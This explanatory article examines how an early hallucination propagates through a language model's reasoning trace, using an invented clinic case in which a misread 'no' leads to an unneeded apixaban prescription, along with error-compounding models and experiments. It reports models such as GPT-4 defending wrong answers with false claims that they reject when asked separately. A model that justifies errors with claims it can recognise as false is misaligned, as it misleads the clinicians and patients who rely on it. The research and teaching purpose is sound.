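# How an early hallucination spreads through an AI model's reasoning, in medicine and other high-stakes settings

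## What it means for an early error to spread through a chain of reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large collections of text to predict how a text will continue. Such models run the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which doctors, lawyers and patients use to summarise records, look up rules and suggest diagnoses. Before answering a hard question, many models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a *reasoning chain*. The written record of this chain is the *reasoning trace*.

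Writing out the reasoning steps often improves a model's answer, but it also makes the answer depend on those steps, and the model can get one wrong. A statement by a model that is false or has no support in its input or in established knowledge is usually called a *hallucination*. Later steps can build on an early hallucination, and the chain can end in a wrong diagnosis even if each of those later steps is sound in itself. The danger depends largely on how often models catch the mistake along the way.

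### How a model's own words become its input

Models produce text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The program picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called *autoregressive* generation. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to judge machine reasoning, describes the reasoning trace as a product of it.

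Write q for the question and s₁, s₂, … sₜ for the steps. The probability of a whole trace is then a product:

P(s₁, …, sₜ | q) = P(s₁ | q) × P(s₂ | q, s₁) × … × P(sₜ | q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

From the second factor on, the model's earlier steps appear to the right of the bar, along with the question. If a doctor pastes a patient's record into a chat window and the model writes a sentence about it, the model conditions everything it writes next on both the record and that sentence. Chat programs mark which words are the user's and which are the model's, but they don't mark which statements have been checked and which are guesses.

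In most human writing, later sentences agree with earlier ones. A model that has learned from such writing tends to give higher probability to continuations that fit the text so far, including its own mistakes. Researchers in 2023 named this pattern "hallucination snowballing". The model can still correct the mistake, because the patient's record is still in the text and a continuation such as "Wait, that is not in the note" always has some probability, though only experiments can show how large that probability is in practice.

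### An invented case

The following case is invented. A clinic note describes a 72-year-old with hypertension (high blood pressure) who weighs 80 kilograms and has normal kidney function. The note includes the words "no history of atrial fibrillation". Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting and so make bleeding more likely. A doctor asks a model whether the patient needs any new medication. The model misses the word "no" and writes four reasoning steps.

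| Step in the invented trace | Does it follow from its premises? | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient has a history of atrial fibrillation. | No: the note states the opposite | No |
| 2. Age 72 gives one point and hypertension gives one, so the CHA2DS2-VA stroke-risk score is 2. | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Patients with atrial fibrillation and a score of 2 or more should receive an anticoagulant, so this patient should. | Yes | The rule, yes; its use for this patient, no |
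| 4. No reason for a lower dose applies, so the patient should take apixaban, 5 mg twice daily. | Yes | The dose rule, yes; the need for the drug, no |

The medical rules in this trace are real and come from *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation*, by Van Gelder, Rienstra and colleagues (2024). The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) lists no later guidelines on the subject. The CHA2DS2-VA score gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease and an age of 65 to 74, and two points each for an age of 75 or more and an earlier stroke or similar clot. The invented patient scores 1 + 1 = 2. Van Gelder and colleagues recommend an anticoagulant at a score of 2 or more and advise doctors to consider one at a score of 1. They reserve the lower dose of apixaban for patients who meet two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60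 kilograms or less, and a high level of creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. This patient meets none of the criteria.

So a cardiologist who checked the arithmetic, the threshold and the dose would find nothing to correct. Step 2 is true despite the false history, because any 72-year-old with hypertension and no other risk factor scores 2, whatever their heart rhythm. The false history causes the error at step 3, where the model applies a rule for people with atrial fibrillation to this patient.

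The error could cause real harm. According to Van Gelder and colleagues, anticoagulants have a known benefit only in "clinical" atrial fibrillation, which is documented on an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). They also describe the NOAH trial of 2,536 people whose heart monitors had picked up fast rhythms without symptoms. The anticoagulant edoxaban did not significantly lower the combined rate of cardiovascular death, stroke and embolism, and the combined rate of death and major bleeding was about 31% higher than with placebo. The invented patient has less reason to take the drug than the people in NOAH had.

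Van Gelder and colleagues require an ECG before anyone starts to score a patient's risk, to guard against wrong diagnoses. The invented trace omits this check. A model that made the check would find no ECG in the note and would have a reason to go back to the history. That would allow for *recovery*, in which a later step identifies an earlier error and the reasoning stops relying on it. A trace has not recovered if it corrects the history in a fifth step but still ends with a prescription for apixaban.

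### Validity, groundedness and dependence

The terms *valid* and *grounded* distinguish the columns of the table. A step is valid if it follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. A claim is grounded if the patient record, a source or some other evidence supports it. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate the difference with the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives the year of his death as 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, it is also invalid, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955.

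Research on hallucination often doesn't distinguish between the two. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, the most common definition covers both nonsensical text and text that departs from its source, though some researchers use the word only for text that departs from its source. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use a broader definition that includes any misleading medical content a model generates. Heydari and Alavi (2026) reviewed 21 sources in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found no agreed definition, and concluded that this makes studies hard to compare. In the invented case, only the false history might count as a hallucination under a strict definition, while a broad one would also include the recommendation and the dose.

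To see what depends on what, one needs a notion of *premise*, a statement that a later step takes as given. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give an exact version for mathematical problems. The premises of a step are a set of earlier steps with two properties:

- They suffice: a checker who sees only these steps can verify the new one.
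- None is superfluous: if the checker loses any one of them, verification fails.

If we draw an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it, the trace becomes a graph, and we can follow an error along the arrows. Mukherjee and colleagues call a mistake in the step itself a *native error*, and a valid step with at least one wrong premise an *accumulation error*. Their scheme applies to medicine if we also count the patient record and medical knowledge as possible premises. In the invented trace, step 1 is then a native error, step 2 is correct, and steps 3 and 4 are accumulation errors.

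An *error cascade* is an error at one step that later steps use as a premise, so that it reaches the conclusion. Here, restoring the missing "no" in step 1 removes the support for steps 3 and 4, with no further correction needed. If the model had instead written that the patient is a retired teacher, when the note doesn't mention a profession, that would be an isolated false statement, because no later step uses it. If it had misread the history and also misremembered the standard dose of apixaban, those would be independent errors, and correcting one would leave the other in place. A reviewer who only marks false sentences cannot tell three independent mistakes from one mistake and its two consequences.

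The usual way of labelling data also hides this. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that earlier work on mathematical reasoning discarded every step after the first mistake. Such labels can show where a chain first went wrong, but not whether the later steps built on the error, did not use it or corrected it.

Final answers are a poor guide too, because a chain with a bad step can still reach a correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that the bad step can still do harm when people use the trace for teaching or debugging software, or when the trace guides a program's later actions. A doctor might reject the apixaban but still copy the model's summary into the chart, where the false history would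 remain at the next visit.

### What clinicians already knew about early mistakes

Long before language models existed, doctors had names for early mistakes that persist. *Anchoring* means giving too much weight to an early hypothesis when later evidence arrives. A scoping review, *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, gives the example of a clinician who first mistakes a tear in the aorta for a heart attack, then keeps that diagnosis despite signs that do not fit it. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* describes *premature closure* as settling on a diagnosis "before all the information has been gathered or verified".

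*Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study with simulated emergencies, found that anchoring was associated with premature closure and with delay in reaching the right diagnosis. It also describes a way to overcome anchoring, which is to look for further data both for and against the first hypothesis. A model would need to do something similar to recover from an early error.

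*Diagnostic momentum* is the tendency of clinicians to treat a diagnostic label as more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next. *A Case Report of Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia Presenting as Bilateral Knee Pain* describes it as a consequence of anchoring. In its example, a triage note records that a patient with heart failure has shortness of breath and swollen legs. The emergency clinician continues the work-up for heart failure and never considers a clot in the lungs.

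In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an early misleading detail on diagnosis. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a conspicuous, misleading detail at the beginning, some with one at the end and some with none. One case described a man with cirrhosis of the liver who had had prostate cancer surgery five years before, and the tempting wrong answer was that the cancer had returned. On a scale where 1 is a fully correct diagnosis, the students averaged 0.27 without the misleading detail, 0.17 with it at the end and 0.11 with it at the beginning. Only the early detail sped up their reading, from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word.

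Al Essa and colleagues interpret the shorter times as premature closure, but acknowledge that confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports the first idea) could also explain them. They had also told the students to work fast and that first impressions are often right, which may have increased the effect. The difference in accuracy between early and late cues was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that misleading details do harm than that they do more harm when they come early.

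Kim and colleagues see a parallel to anchoring when a language model relies on the opening of a prompt and neglects what comes later, and to premature closure when it settles on one plausible conclusion without working through the alternatives. This seems right as a description of behaviour, and researchers can test it the way Al Essa and colleagues tested students, by moving the misleading detail, keeping everything else the same and comparing the answers.

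The causes differ, however. Kim and colleagues trace clinicians' biases to mental shortcuts, emotion and the limits of memory, and models' hallucinations to correlations in the training data and limits of the architecture. Reading time also has no obvious counterpart in models, since a model does not skim the second half of a record to finish sooner. Clinical anchoring also usually starts from something true. The man with cirrhosis had indeed had prostate cancer, but the students gave that fact too much weight. In the invented case, the starting point is false, so even flawless reasoning from it leads to the wrong prescription.

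Diagnostic momentum fits best when one reader passes text to another, for instance when a model's summary enters the chart and another clinician or model relies on it. It fits a single reasoning trace less closely because nobody passes the label on, although a guess in the second step can easily reappear as fact in the fifth.

### Where the first error arises

The invented trace began when the model misread its input. Kim and colleagues call this type of error *input-conflicting*. Their example is a model that suggests amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. The trace's unnecessary apixaban prescription could also have started in other ways.

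A model might read the history correctly but recall a rule that does not exist, such as a guideline that recommends anticoagulants for hypertension alone. Kim and colleagues call this kind of false recall *memory-based*. Or the model might draw a wrong inference from a true premise, such as concluding that a patient must have atrial fibrillation because the note mentions palpitations. False recall and wrong inference can be hard to tell apart. Kim and colleagues list the claim that lung infections are the main cause of heart failure as a reasoning error, but a reader who sees only that sentence could also take it for a false memory.

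The false statement can also come from outside the model. A referral letter may contain another patient's diagnosis, the user may be mistaken, or other software may introduce an error. Kim and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which a speech-recognition program added "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a drug that does not exist, to a patient's words. A second model that summarised this transcript faithfully would repeat the error.

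There is little evidence on how common each origin is. Heydari and Alavi report that Kim and colleagues attributed more than 64% of hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than to gaps in knowledge. But that figure covers all hallucinations, not specifically the first in a chain, and it does not include separate counts of misread notes or false statements from outside.

The origin of an error determines what a model would have to check to recover from it. If the model misread the note, rereading it is enough, because the correct words are still in the input. The model can also correct a wrong inference from the text alone by working through the step again. False recall usually requires an outside source, such as the guideline itself, because the model may recall the same wrong answer a second time. If the referral letter is wrong, the false history will match the record, so the doctor would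 need an ECG or a call to the colleague who wrote the letter.

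## Mathematical models of how errors add up and are repaired

### One chance of error at every step

Suppose that a reasoning chain has n steps, that the language model gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and that the answer is right only if every step is. The probability of a right answer is then pⁿ. With p = 0.98 and 20 steps, this is about 67%, so the answer is wrong about one time in three. Even with p = 0.99, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the probability falls below one half at 69 steps.

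If e is the probability of an error at one step, then p = 1 − e. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof that (1 − e)ⁿ is never larger than exp(−en), where exp(x) is 2.718… raised to the power x. The probability of success therefore declines exponentially with the length of the chain. Halving e allows a chain about twice as long at the same risk, but with any constant e above zero, failure becomes almost certain if the chain is long enough.

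The best-known use of this formula is Yann LeCun's argument against autoregressive language models. LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and then also at Meta, applied the formula to tokens instead of steps in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard. He defined e as the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, and wrote that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

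The Harvard slide includes no conditions, but LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in an interview with the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and the slides he showed at New York University (LeCun, 2025) include this assumption next to the formula. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) still advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models, but there he mostly discusses how little a system can learn about the physical world from text.

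### Replies to the argument

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone.

The probability that a chain of reasoning has no errors can be calculated without assuming that its steps are independent. Let eₖ be the probability of an error at step k if all earlier steps were right. The probability that a chain of n steps has no errors is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that its own bound doesn't require independence either, because it uses only error rates after a correct history. If those rates all stay above a fixed level, the product shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. A long chain can avoid this decline if the rates fall as the text grows,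 if many of the steps don't affect the answer, or if the language model repairs its errors.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens have little bearing on the answer. They cite measurements in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. In the invented trace, the words "has a history of" decide the prescription, while most of the others only have to be grammatical. Arbuzov and colleagues give these key tokens an error rate of their own. With k key tokens among n,

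P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_non, the error rate of the other tokens, approaches zero as context accumulates. Take a text of 1,000 tokens. If every token has an error rate of 1%, the chance of a correct text is about 1 in 23,000. If only 90 tokens carry that risk and the rest carry none, it is about 40%.

How far this answers LeCun's argument depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the total number of tokens, n. If key tokens remain a fixed 9% of the text, the decline is still exponential, but about eleven times slower. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decline by assuming that k grows more slowly than n, or stops growing once the text has established the main facts. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

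The possibility of repair also changes what e means. If a language model writes a false statement and corrects it two sentences later, the text has not left the set of correct answers in LeCun's sense. His formula could then hold with an e far below the rate at which models write false statements. How far below depends on how often models correct those statements.

When Lex Fridman suggested that training data might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun replied that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are too varied to cover. His reply is mainly about which questions have a high e, rather than about repair. It suggests that a model could have a reassuringly low average error rate but a much higher one for patients with unusual presentations.

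### A two-state model with repair

To include repair, let a chain be *clean* after a given step if it contains no unresolved error, and *corrupted* if it does. At each step, a clean chain becomes corrupted with probability e, and a corrupted chain becomes clean again with probability r. Write cₙ for the probability that the chain is corrupted after n steps, starting from c₀ = 0. A chain is corrupted after the next step if it was corrupted already and no repair took place, or if it was clean and an error came in:

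cₙ₊₁ = cₙ(1 − r) + (1 − cₙ)e = e + (1 − e − r)cₙ

This rule leaves exactly one value unchanged, namely e/(e + r). Each step multiplies the distance from that value by (1 − e − r). Since the distance at the start is e/(e + r),

cₙ = e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ)

When r = 0, this reduces to 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, the failure rate of the simplest model. The following table uses e = 0.02 throughout. The values of e and r are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

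| Repair probability per step | Corrupted after 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| r = 0.05 | 9% | 22% | 29% |
| r = 0.2 | 6% | 9% | 9% |

Repair makes little difference in a chain of five steps but a very large one in a chain of a hundred. Without repair, corruption becomes almost certain as the chain grows, but repair makes the risk level off at e/(e + r), which is roughly e/r when errors are much rarer than repairs. Doubling the repair rate r then lowers this limit about as much as halving the error rate e.

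*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the same two states but lets both probabilities vary from step to step, and a trained network estimates them from the text. It counts a step as a repair if the step resolves or supersedes an earlier error, which is close to the definition of recovery used for the apixaban case.

With constant rates, the two-state model also implies that early errors are the least dangerous. If r = 0.2, an error at step 1 of 20 has 19 chances to be repaired, and the probability that it survives all of them is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%. An error at step 20 has no later step at which it could be repaired. If early errors are especially harmful, as the clinical idea of anchoring suggests, then some part of this model must be wrong.

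### What the two-state model omits

The constant r is the most likely candidate. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes reasoning as a graph of statements, in which any extension of the graph inherits the errors already there. Only a step that modifies or deletes statements can remove those errors. In the invented trace, a model that rereads the note right after step 1 only has to withdraw one sentence. After step 4, it must also withdraw the recommendation and the dose, and by then three steps of text are consistent with each other. If r starts at 0.2 and halves with every further step, about 65% of errors are never repaired, however long the chain, and an error at step 1 is almost as likely to survive as one near the end.

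How the model writes its reasoning may also affect r. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) varied how often a model wrote out the current state of a problem it was simplifying. When the model wrote the state often, an error in one state carried over into later ones. When it wrote the state less often, it was more likely to recover, but its intermediate steps were less accurate. When the researchers inserted a state from a different problem, the model that wrote the state often tended to ignore its earlier reasoning and correctly simplify the inserted state. This suggests that writing out the state often keeps each step accurate but can also make errors harder to correct.

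The error rate may also rise once an error is in the context. *The Deterministic Horizon* found that models made a mistake in tracking the state of a problem in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a faulty one. An error could be making later errors more likely, or the difference could come from hard problems, on which a model errs more often at every step. If errors do make later errors more likely, a corrupted chain will often contain several, and repairing one will leave the others in place.

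Both omissions make the two-state model too optimistic, but it is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every unresolved error, including the invented "retired teacher" that no later step uses. If only one error in five serves as a premise for the answer, the relevant e is 0.004 instead of 0.02. The risk after 20 steps is then about 8% without any repair, close to the 9% with frequent repair when every error counted.

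Finally, some consequences cannot be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a third state, failure, which a contaminated run enters with probability b per step and never leaves. If each step can bring either repair or failure, the share of contaminated episodes that end in failure is b/(b + r). With b = 0.05, one of the paper's illustrative values, this share is one half when r = 0.05 and one fifth when r = 0.2. The total risk no longer levels off, because every new error brings another chance of permanent failure. This version suits a system that acts on its conclusions, such as software that sends the apixaban order to a pharmacy, where a correction in the next step may come too late.

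### Snowball errors as lost information

A different approach starts from information theory. Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguish the implicit thought at step l, here Tₗ, from the text that the model writes for it, Rₗ. The entropy H(Tₗ) measures a reader's uncertainty about the thought before reading the text. The mutual information I(Tₗ; Rₗ) measures how much of this uncertainty the text removes. Gan and colleagues define the *information loss* at the step as what remains:

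H(Tₗ | Rₗ) = H(Tₗ) − I(Tₗ; Rₗ)

The *snowball error* at step l, here Sₗ, is the sum of the losses at all earlier steps. A reasoning error occurs when a reader who tries to reconstruct the thought from the text gets it wrong. From Fano's inequality, a standard result that links remaining uncertainty to wrong guesses, they derive a lower bound:

P(error at step l) ≥ (Sₗ/(l − 1) − h) / log(M − 1)

Here M is the number of possible thoughts at the step, and h is the entropy of whether or not an error occurs, which is at most one bit. For example, with nine possible thoughts and an average earlier loss of 1.6 bits, the error probability is at least (1.6 − 1)/3, or 20%.

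The proof assumes that mutual information falls from step to step. It also assumes that the entropy of each thought is at least the average of the earlier ones, on the grounds that the model keeps introducing new information. Together, these assumptions imply that each step loses at least as much as the earlier steps did on average. But Sₗ/(l − 1) is an average, so if every step loses the same amount, the bound stays flat however long the chain is. It rises only if later steps lose more than earlier ones. The theorem therefore shows that the risk of error grows if the loss grows, but it does not explain why the loss should grow.

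This kind of error is also different from hallucination. The sentence "The patient has a history of atrial fibrillation" expresses the model's misreading, and a reader could reconstruct the thought exactly, but the thought would still be false.

The experiments by Gan and colleagues come closer to measuring truth, because they use rewritten correct solutions as a stand-in for the thoughts. They had three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ten times. The estimated mutual information per token fell almost exponentially as the average answer length grew, and two larger models showed a similar pattern.

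This evidence is weaker than it looks. It compares longer answers with shorter ones, not later steps with earlier steps of the same answer, and a model may write more because it is already failing to solve the problem. Dividing by length also lowers the figure for long answers even when the total is the same. However, Gan and colleagues repeated the analysis within each of the five difficulty levels of another benchmark, MATH-500, and found the same decline, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain all of it.

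For the rest of their analysis, they assume that if the previous step was correct, step l is correct with probability λ × exp(−l), up to a maximum of 1. The chance that a whole chain is correct then falls much faster than pⁿ. If λ is set so that the first five steps are certain to be correct, the sixth is correct with probability 37%, the seventh with 14% and the eighth with 5%, so only about one in 400 eight-step chains is entirely correct. Gan and colleagues say they chose this form for convenience, and show in an appendix that their main results need only a probability that declines towards zero. Even that weaker assumption conflicts with the view of Arbuzov and colleagues that risk can level off. Their model also leaves no room for repair, since a chain counts as correct only if all its steps are.

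### Sampling and searching over several chains

Gan and colleagues ask why it helps to generate several candidates for a step and choose among them. If one attempt at a step is correct with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A person or program must then select a correct attempt. If the selector succeeds with probability s, the step succeeds with probability s × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ), and the selector's errors compound over a long chain just as the model's do.

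Gan and colleagues conclude that sampling helps only if s exceeds 1/k. They derive this condition by comparing upper bounds, and it is a fair guide only when p is small. If a single attempt is already right 98% of the time, a selector choosing among four candidates must be right more than 98% of the time to improve on it. A selector that is right 90% of the time would cut the success rate of a 20-step chain from 67% to 12%.

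Selection can happen at every step, as in tree search, or once at the end, as in *best-of-N*, where the model writes N complete chains and the selector picks one. Tree search gives the selector more chances to drop a bad step but also more chances to choose wrongly. Gan and colleagues argue that total computation and the quality of the selector matter more than the choice between these methods. Their results on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, support this only in part. Tree search solved 64.8% of the puzzles. Best-of-N solved about 67% when it used as many model calls as tree search (18 chains), but only 39% when it used as many reasoning steps (6 chains).

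Another option is to check each step before the chain continues. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) derives the accuracy of a model with an imperfect checker from the share of wrong steps the checker accepts and the share of correct steps it rejects. If the checker accepts 30% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of correct ones, and the model retries after each rejection, an error rate of 2% per step falls to about 0.7%. The failure rate of a 20-step chain then falls from 33% to about 13%, assuming that errors the checker misses are not repaired later.

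All these gains depend on errors being independent, here between candidates or between the model and its checker. If a model overlooks the same "no" every time it reads the note, all five chains will contain the same false history and agree on apixaban. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore expect majority votes to help with reasoning slips, which differ between samples, but not with gaps in knowledge, which recur in every sample. They cannot tell in advance which kind a given error is.

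### Quantities that tell the models apart

Miranda proposes fitting both the simple formula and a two-state chain with repair to curves of success against length, to see which fits better. Such curves alone cannot show whether a language model repairs its errors. Suppose that a model never errs on ten questions out of eleven, and that on the remaining one it errs with probability 0.22 per step and never repairs anything. The probability of corruption after n steps is then 1/11 × (1 − 0.78ⁿ). The two-state chain with e = 0.02 and r = 0.2 gives the same expression at every length, even though it includes frequent repair. LeCun's remark about rare questions describes a mixture of this kind.

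An experiment therefore has to look inside the chains and measure several things:

- The error rate at each position when all earlier steps are correct. Researchers can supply those steps themselves. The simplest model predicts a constant rate, Gan and colleagues a rising one, and Arbuzov and colleagues a falling one for most tokens.
- The error rate on the same questions in a *rollout*, a test in which each step receives the model's own earlier outputs. Any excess over the rate with correct steps shows the effect of the model's own mistakes, without the confusion between hard problems and contagious errors.
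- The repair rate, according to how many steps have passed since the error and how many already rely on it. *Error injection*, in which researchers plant a known error, fixes the starting point. A planted error may be easier or harder for a model to notice than one of its own, so both need testing, and only trials on diagnostic cases can supply the rate for diagnosis.
- The share of unrepaired errors that change the answer. To find it, researchers can correct the error, let the model write the rest of the chain again and compare the conclusions.
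- How often separate chains for the same question contain the same error, which limits what voting or searching can achieve.

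## Experiments on error spread in mathematics, factual questions and groups of models

### Wrong answers that models went on to defend

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, coined the term "hallucination snowballing" and tested two models of the time for it, ChatGPT (in its GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

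- Is a given number prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator both represent a given state and study at a given university? The right answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? Again, the right answer was always no.

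A model that answers one of these questions wrongly has to support its answer with a claim that is easy to check, namely a factor, a senator or a flight. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a new conversation, GPT-4 answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this check for every wrong answer, extracting the false claim and asking the same model about it in a new conversation. They also reran all the questions with the added sentence "Let's think step by step", so that the models reasoned before they answered.

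| Model and question set | Wrong answers | False claims the model rejected when asked separately | Wrong answers after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, primes | 68% | 37% | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, senators | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, flights | 82% | 97% | 28% |
| GPT-4, primes | 75% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-4, senators | 87% | 74% | 0% |
| GPT-4, flights | 88% | 94% | 4% |

Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. If these claims came from gaps in knowledge, the models should have repeated them when asked directly. The flights are the clearest case, because the question includes the full list, so the model doesn't have to remember anything. GPT-4 described a route with a flight from city K to city G. When shown the same list again and asked only about that flight, it replied that the flight didn't exist. The misread clinic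 note in the apixaban case is similar.

The prime questions are weaker evidence. GPT-4 wrongly said "no" to three quarters of them, and "no" is also the right answer when someone asks whether a false factor divides the number. A model that tends to say "no" would make the mistake and then appear to detect it. That tendency can't explain the results on the flight questions, where GPT-4 first said "yes" and then "no". A stricter test would change the model's first word and check whether the false claims disappear, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do this.

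Zhang and colleagues had expected these failures because the models usually answer before they explain. GPT-4 began its reply with "yes" or "no" in 95.67% of cases and ChatGPT in 98.40%, but the questions about primes and flight routes take several steps to work out. According to a theoretical result they cite, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) can't solve large problems of this kind while producing a single token, unless some widely believed conjectures in mathematics are false. The first word is therefore often a guess, and the explanation that follows has to fit it.

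With step-by-step reasoning, the average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 (about 95%) contained a false claim that it rejected elsewhere, which Zhang and colleagues present as a sign that the problem persists. But such answers fell from 72% to under 4% of all questions, so reasoning before answering prevented most of them.

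The remaining errors resemble those that matter in a diagnosis, because they arose inside the reasoning. In one error cascade, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, although the list contained only two. It then picked the invented flight as the only one that could lead to the destination. When asked about that flight separately, ChatGPT identified it as false.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to break the pattern by making token choice more random, but both kinds of error stayed about as frequent. They did see GPT-4 mark a wrong first answer as incorrect and revise it, but only in "a limited number of cases", and they give no rate.

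### Errors planted in a model's own record

*The Deterministic Horizon* found that models made errors almost three times as often after a faulty step as after a correct one, but a hard problem could have caused both errors. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, researchers have to control the number of earlier errors while keeping the problem the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task in which each step is almost trivial.

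The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (42) and "river" (−17), the total goes from 0 to 42 to 25. The model doesn't have to plan or remember facts from training. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group tested, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

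Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The score therefore falls only when the model makes new mistakes, which Mukherjee and colleagues call native errors, and not when it carries forward old ones, which they call accumulation errors.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows that a long text alone reduces accuracy. Errors in the history reduced it further, and accuracy kept falling as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*.

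Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model each have more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. These larger models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct but, like the smaller models, got worse when it contained errors.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and the ability to learn a task from a few worked examples in a prompt both arise because models continue a text in a likely way. A record full of wrong sums is also a set of examples, and its most likely continuation is another wrong sum. The experiment shows that errors in the context raise the rate of new ones, an effect that the two-state model leaves out.

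How much they raise it probably depends on the difficulty of the step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used models from the same Qwen3 family but asked them only to add 1 to a counter, which they wrote down and read back at every step. The count stayed correct over lengths at which the running total fails. Adding a two-digit number after a lookup is more error-prone than adding 1, and most clinical inferences are more error-prone still.

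The result was different for *thinking models*, which developers train to write a long reasoning trace before each reply, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. At turn 100, the thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate with a history of only wrong answers as with a correct history. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect, and asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

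Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, reinforcement learning may make a model less inclined to continue a text in its existing style, because training rewards only the result. Second, a thinking model starts each turn without the traces from earlier turns in its context, so it works on each turn more or less afresh. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary models also did better when the researchers deleted the history.

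The second explanation limits how far the result applies to diagnosis. If a model misreads the patient's history in step 1 of a trace, the error is still in the trace when the model writes step 5. A thinking model may be unaffected by mistakes in its previous replies and still build on a mistake in its current trace.

Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning is a significant cause of failure in tests of *agents*, programs in which a model takes a series of actions, as well as in arithmetic. The agent tests include simulated household tasks and online shopping.

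### False equations in a user's question

An early error can also come from the user. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, gave eight models 400 mathematics questions together with false equations. The questions, 100 from each of four standard collections, all needed at least five steps to solve. GPT-4 wrote correct equations for each question, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then made them false by changing a number, replacing a plus with a minus or swapping two terms, to resemble human mistakes.

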